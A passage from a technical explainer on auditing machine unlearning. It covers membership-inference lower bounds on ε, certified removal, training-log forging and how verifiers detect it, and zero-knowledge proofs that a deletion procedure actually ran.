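1. The auditor sets some records aside, picks half of them at random as the forget set and never uses the other half.
2. The auditor trains a model on the retain set and the forget set, then runs the unlearning procedure.
3. An attack like LiRA guesses which records the procedure removed and which never entered training. It can skip the records it is unsure about.
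4. The auditor repeats this several times and converts the number of correct guesses into a lower limit on *ε*, with 95% confidence.

On CIFAR-100, with a random forget set, the lower limit was 81.5 for continued training on the retain set and 79.5 for gradient ascent on the forget set. These limits are high partly because they cover the removal of thousands of photographs at once, so they can't be compared with the 3.0 for a single record. Such high limits are possible after only ten runs because the audit makes thousands of guesses in each run. A simpler audit that distinguishes between two possible forget sets would give a lower limit of zero after ten runs, even if every guess were correct, because ten runs are too few to rule out luck.

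On a model trained to predict Shakespeare's text, the lower limit on *ε* for gradient ascent was only 0.17. This does not establish that gradient ascent works well on text, because the true *ε* may be close to 0.17 or far above it.

### Guarantees that come from a proof

Certified removal supplies the missing upper limit with a mathematical proof. A common approach is to prove that a cheap update brings the parameters within a certain distance of the retrained ones, then add enough random noise to hide a gap of that size. Suppose a model has one parameter, and a proof shows that the update lands within 0.1 of the retrained value. The developer adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at *x* is proportional to

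exp(−|*x* − *c*| / *s*)

where *c* is the centre and *s* sets the spread. Moving the centre by 0.1 changes this density by a factor of at most exp(0.1/*s*). If *s* is 0.1, the factor is at most *e*, so *ε* is 1 and *δ* is 0. The comparison is with a retrained model that has the same noise added. Halving *ε* takes twice as much noise, which makes the model less accurate.

The next table shows the highest true positive rate that any attack on the finished model can reach when *δ* is 0.

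| Certified *ε* | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99% | 15% |

A certificate with a small *ε* is therefore much stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, but one with a large *ε* guarantees very little.

The proof also has to apply to the model in question. Most proofs assume that the loss is convex, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, but the loss of a neural network is not. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* tests a method, certified for convex losses, that estimates the effect of removal from the curvature of the loss and then adds noise. On a CIFAR-100 network with a random forget set, the lower limit on *ε* was 142.5, the highest of any method tested. The attack was useful here because it exposed a guarantee whose conditions did not hold.

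The researchers also tested a method whose proof does cover neural networks. It keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of zero, adds noise at each step, and then trains on the retain set to recover accuracy. The audit's lower limit was about zero at every setting, even when the certified *ε* was 100,000. This result is consistent with the certificate but hardly supports it. An upper limit of 100,000 and a lower limit of zero rule out practically nothing, so the true *ε* could be almost anywhere in between.

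The two limits were closer on a simple convex problem, where the certified *ε* was 10 and the audit found that the true value was at least 2.5.

A certificate describes a procedure, so it protects people only if the company ran that procedure. It may not be possible to tell from the finished model whether the company did.

### Two datasets, one model

An average age of 54 could come from five patients aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, or from four others aged 44, 50, 58 and 64. The average alone does not show whether the 90-year-old was included. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a trained neural network likewise does not show whether a particular example was used to train it, and that even a complete record of the training is not enough to tell.

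A *training log* lists the parameters before each training step and the batch of records used in that step. A verifier can check a log by repeating each step from the saved parameters with the listed batch, then comparing the result with the next saved parameters. The match is rarely exact because computers round numbers differently, so the verifier accepts small differences.

Each step depends on the records only through their average gradient:

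*w*_new = *w*_old − *η* × (*g*₁ + … + *g_b*)/*b*

where *w* stands for the parameters, *η* for the step size, *b* for the number of records in the batch, and *g_i* for the gradient of the loss on record *i*. Suppose a model has one parameter and the gradients in a batch are 2, 4, 5 and 9. Their average is 5. A batch with gradients of 3, 4, 6 and 7 has the same average, so it produces the same update. If someone asks the company to delete the record with gradient 9, the company can put the second batch in the log and leave the model alone. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

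To forge a step, they do the following:

1. Draw a random pool of training records that excludes the one to be deleted.
2. Assemble many random batches from this pool.
3. Compute the update that each batch would produce, and keep the batch whose result is closest to the parameters in the original log.

The forger repeats this for every step that used the record, usually one per pass through the data.

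Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet5 and MNIST. In 100 trials with batches of 1,000 pictures, the forged parameters were about 10⁻⁶ away from the originals. When they drew all the replacements from only 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches helped most, because the average gradient varies less between large batches. They also prove that forging can meet any tolerance above zero if the forger can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data.

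They conclude that neither a finished model nor its log can prove that a record was not used. In their view, anyone auditing the company can verify only that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. They apply this to both approximate and exact unlearning. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) agrees that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds the practical problem that an outside verifier usually has no model trained without the record for comparison.

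Thudi and colleagues go further and argue that forging makes approximate unlearning ill-defined, since a company could call its unchanged model "unlearned". This argument is less convincing because a forged log shows only that training without the record could have produced the model, not that it was likely to. Suppose a language model recites a deleted letter word for word. Some chosen sequence of other texts might lead to the same parameters, but ordinary random sampling would almost never select it, so the model would still be easy to distinguish from typical models retrained without the letter.

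They anticipate part of this objection by noting that a company could rig its sampling to make the forged sequences more common. But rigged sampling is a different procedure from ordinary retraining, and a verifier can rule it out only by checking how the company chose its batches. So their conclusion about auditing still holds, even if their argument against defining unlearning by its results fails.

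### Refuting a membership claim

Forging could also help a company deny that it ever used a record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which someone runs a membership attack on a public model and accuses its owner of training on her data. The owner replies with a forged log that omits her record.

Forging a separate log for every record would take too much computation, so Kong and colleagues reuse replacement batches and use one log for each group of records. With 50,000 records and groups of ten, this reduces gradient computations by a factor of about 1,700. They report valid logs for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST and 87.8% in CIFAR-10.

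Kong and colleagues call a forgery "valid" only if the model rebuilt from the forged batches stays close to the original and membership attacks give the same answers on both. They tried five attacks, including LiRA. If an attack still labels the woman's record a member when the model was rebuilt without it, the owner can argue that the label proves nothing. But the percentages do not show that the forged steps would pass a verifier who knew how large ordinary rounding errors are.

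Forging also fails for unusual records. In logistic regression, the gradient for a record is its list of inputs multiplied by the model's error on it. If a single patient in a dataset has a rare genetic marker, only her record can change the parameter for that marker. When the model trains on one record at a time, no other record can produce her update. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this result and expect the same difficulty with outliers in other models. This limits the damage from forging, because unusual records also tend to be the easiest to detect.

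Kong and colleagues state that their results do not apply to audits that developers run on their own models. A developer who tests an unlearning method honestly has no reason to forge a log. The problem arises when an outsider has to trust the developer.

### Can a forged log pass inspection?

Forging works only if the verifier mistakes the forger's errors for rounding errors. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which nobody can forge a particular training step. A verifier can check these conditions quickly on the saved parameters, and they held at every point the researchers sampled. In a talk of the same name, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over whether a company had trained on an artist's work.

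This approach allows no error at all. The argument is that a computer repeats a calculation exactly if it has the same hardware, software and random seeds, so any difference points to cheating. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, confirm that errors can be zero under those conditions but consider them unrealistic as a general rule, because the verifier often lacks the original hardware. They instead measured how large honest errors are. For LeNet5 on MNIST with batches of 100, they found:

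| How the verifier repeats an honest step | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Same type of graphics processor, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Same type, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different type, ordinary settings | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Different type, deterministic settings | about 10⁻⁶ |

They then ran the existing forging attacks. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones at the two higher levels of numerical precision they tested. A verifier who knew the size of honest errors would have rejected these logs easily.

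Replacing a single record in a large batch is easier, because the other records stay the same and hide most of the difference. Errors in these forged steps ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times larger than those in honest steps. Forging worked best when the model already had a low loss on the record, since the record then barely affected the update. Early in training, when losses are high, the forger could rarely find a good replacement. A company that trains for 20 passes has to forge 20 steps for each record, including the early ones, and one bad forgery is enough to expose it.

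The margin shrinks at lower precision. Developers often train with bfloat16, a number format that uses less memory but rounds more coarsely. For LeNet5, bfloat16 raised honest errors to as much as 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. When one record was replaced in a batch of 100, the forger's errors were about the same size as honest ones or ten times larger. Different hardware causes a similar problem. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, a verifier would reject an honest log from another type of processor, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the verifier would accept an error of the size that Thudi and colleagues reported.

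Better forging methods might also exist. Suliman and colleagues show that finding a batch with exactly the right gradient amounts to solving a set of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most of these are useless because they contain impossible records, such as pictures with negative brightness. The researchers suspect that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible but have not proved it. An earlier version of the work, *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think* (Suliman, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024), describes forging as an open problem.

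Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. If records have *d* numbers each and the verifier's tolerance is *ε* (here a distance between gradients, not the privacy measure), the volume of the set of replacements shrinks at least as fast as

*ε*^((*d* − *r*)/2)

where *r* depends on the model and is 2 for linear regression. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels. With a tolerance of 0.01, the expression is 10⁻⁷⁸², so a randomly generated picture would essentially never work.

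However, a forger searches for replacements instead of generating them at random. Dixit and colleagues expect that the results would look abnormal and that statistical tests could detect them. This is plausible for artificial records, but less clear for the attack of Thudi and colleagues, which selects unusual combinations of genuine training records.

On present evidence, the critics are right about the known attacks. A verifier with the full log, similar hardware and high-precision arithmetic should catch a forger. Nobody has shown that this holds for single records in large batches at low precision, or for better attacks. The critics' methods also all require the training log, so they do not help someone who has only the finished model. This supports Thudi and colleagues' view that an audit has to cover the procedure.

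### Proving that the procedure ran

Xue and colleagues warn that a dishonest company can keep the data in use and still pass some existing verification methods. *Verifiable computation* offers stronger evidence. It lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly, and a *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the data. A full scheme for deletion could work as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes a *commitment* to its dataset, a short code that it cannot later match to different data.
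2. After a deletion request, it publishes a commitment to the reduced dataset and proves that the record is no longer included.
3. It retrains or runs an agreed unlearning method, and proves that each new set of parameters follows from the previous one and the committed records.
4. A random process that the company cannot control selects the batches.
5. The verifier checks the proof, which takes much less work than repeating the training.

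Several recent designs use parts of this scheme. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the company commit to its data in advance and produce proofs during fine-tuning, partly because membership tests run afterwards are easy to overinterpret. If the company later unlearns a record, it has to update the proofs or withdraw the old ones. For models that many participants train together, *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) suggests short proofs that let each participant confirm that the operator followed the agreed method. It also discusses recording each deletion on a blockchain, which would make the history of requests hard to alter but would not show that the operator had done the calculation correctly.

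*zkUnlearner* (2025) is designed to resist forging. It picks batches with a verifiable random function, which makes unpredictable choices that anyone can check, so the company cannot choose the batches itself. Random selection does not help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because the copy produces almost the same gradient wherever it appears. The company must therefore also prove how similar each record's update is to the deleted record's, and the system flags those that are too close.

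A flag is not evidence of cheating, because an attack can flag a deleted record even after the model has been honestly retrained without it. For example, two people may have uploaded nearly identical photographs of the same monument. If one of them asks for deletion, retraining keeps the other photograph, and the model may hardly change.

Proving that a company ran a procedure also does not show that the procedure works. If a company proves that it ran two passes of gradient ascent, the attacks on gradient ascent remain just as successful. The proof is most useful as evidence when the procedure is exact retraining, or a certified method with a small *ε* whose conditions hold. The commitment must also cover everything that went into the model, including any earlier model it started from. Thudi and colleagues point out that verifiable computation would not stop a company from forging a dataset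 and then computing correctly with it, so the verifier also needs evidence of where the data came from.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The company has to prove every step of training, and a large model takes many steps. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) calls the time needed to generate such proofs with general-purpose systems "extremely unpractical", and combines two cryptographic techniques to reduce it. Thudi and colleagues expect that checking would also take too much computation for ordinary users, and suggest that a regulator could do it for them. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* notes that schemes of this kind need planning before training, or at least a company that kept the necessary records. They are little help with an existing model that has no such records.

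A regulator could instead rerun a random sample of steps from an ordinary training log. In Kong and colleagues' MNIST experiment, training took 12,000 steps and used each picture 20 times. If a company forged all 20 steps that used a particular picture, a regulator who reran a random tenth of the log would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The regulator would catch the forgery only if that step's error exceeded the tolerance. The regulator would also need access to the training data, and the company would have to save the model's parameters at every step. Saving them takes about 3 gigabytes for LeNet5 and 48 terabytes for a billion-parameter model trained for the same number of steps.
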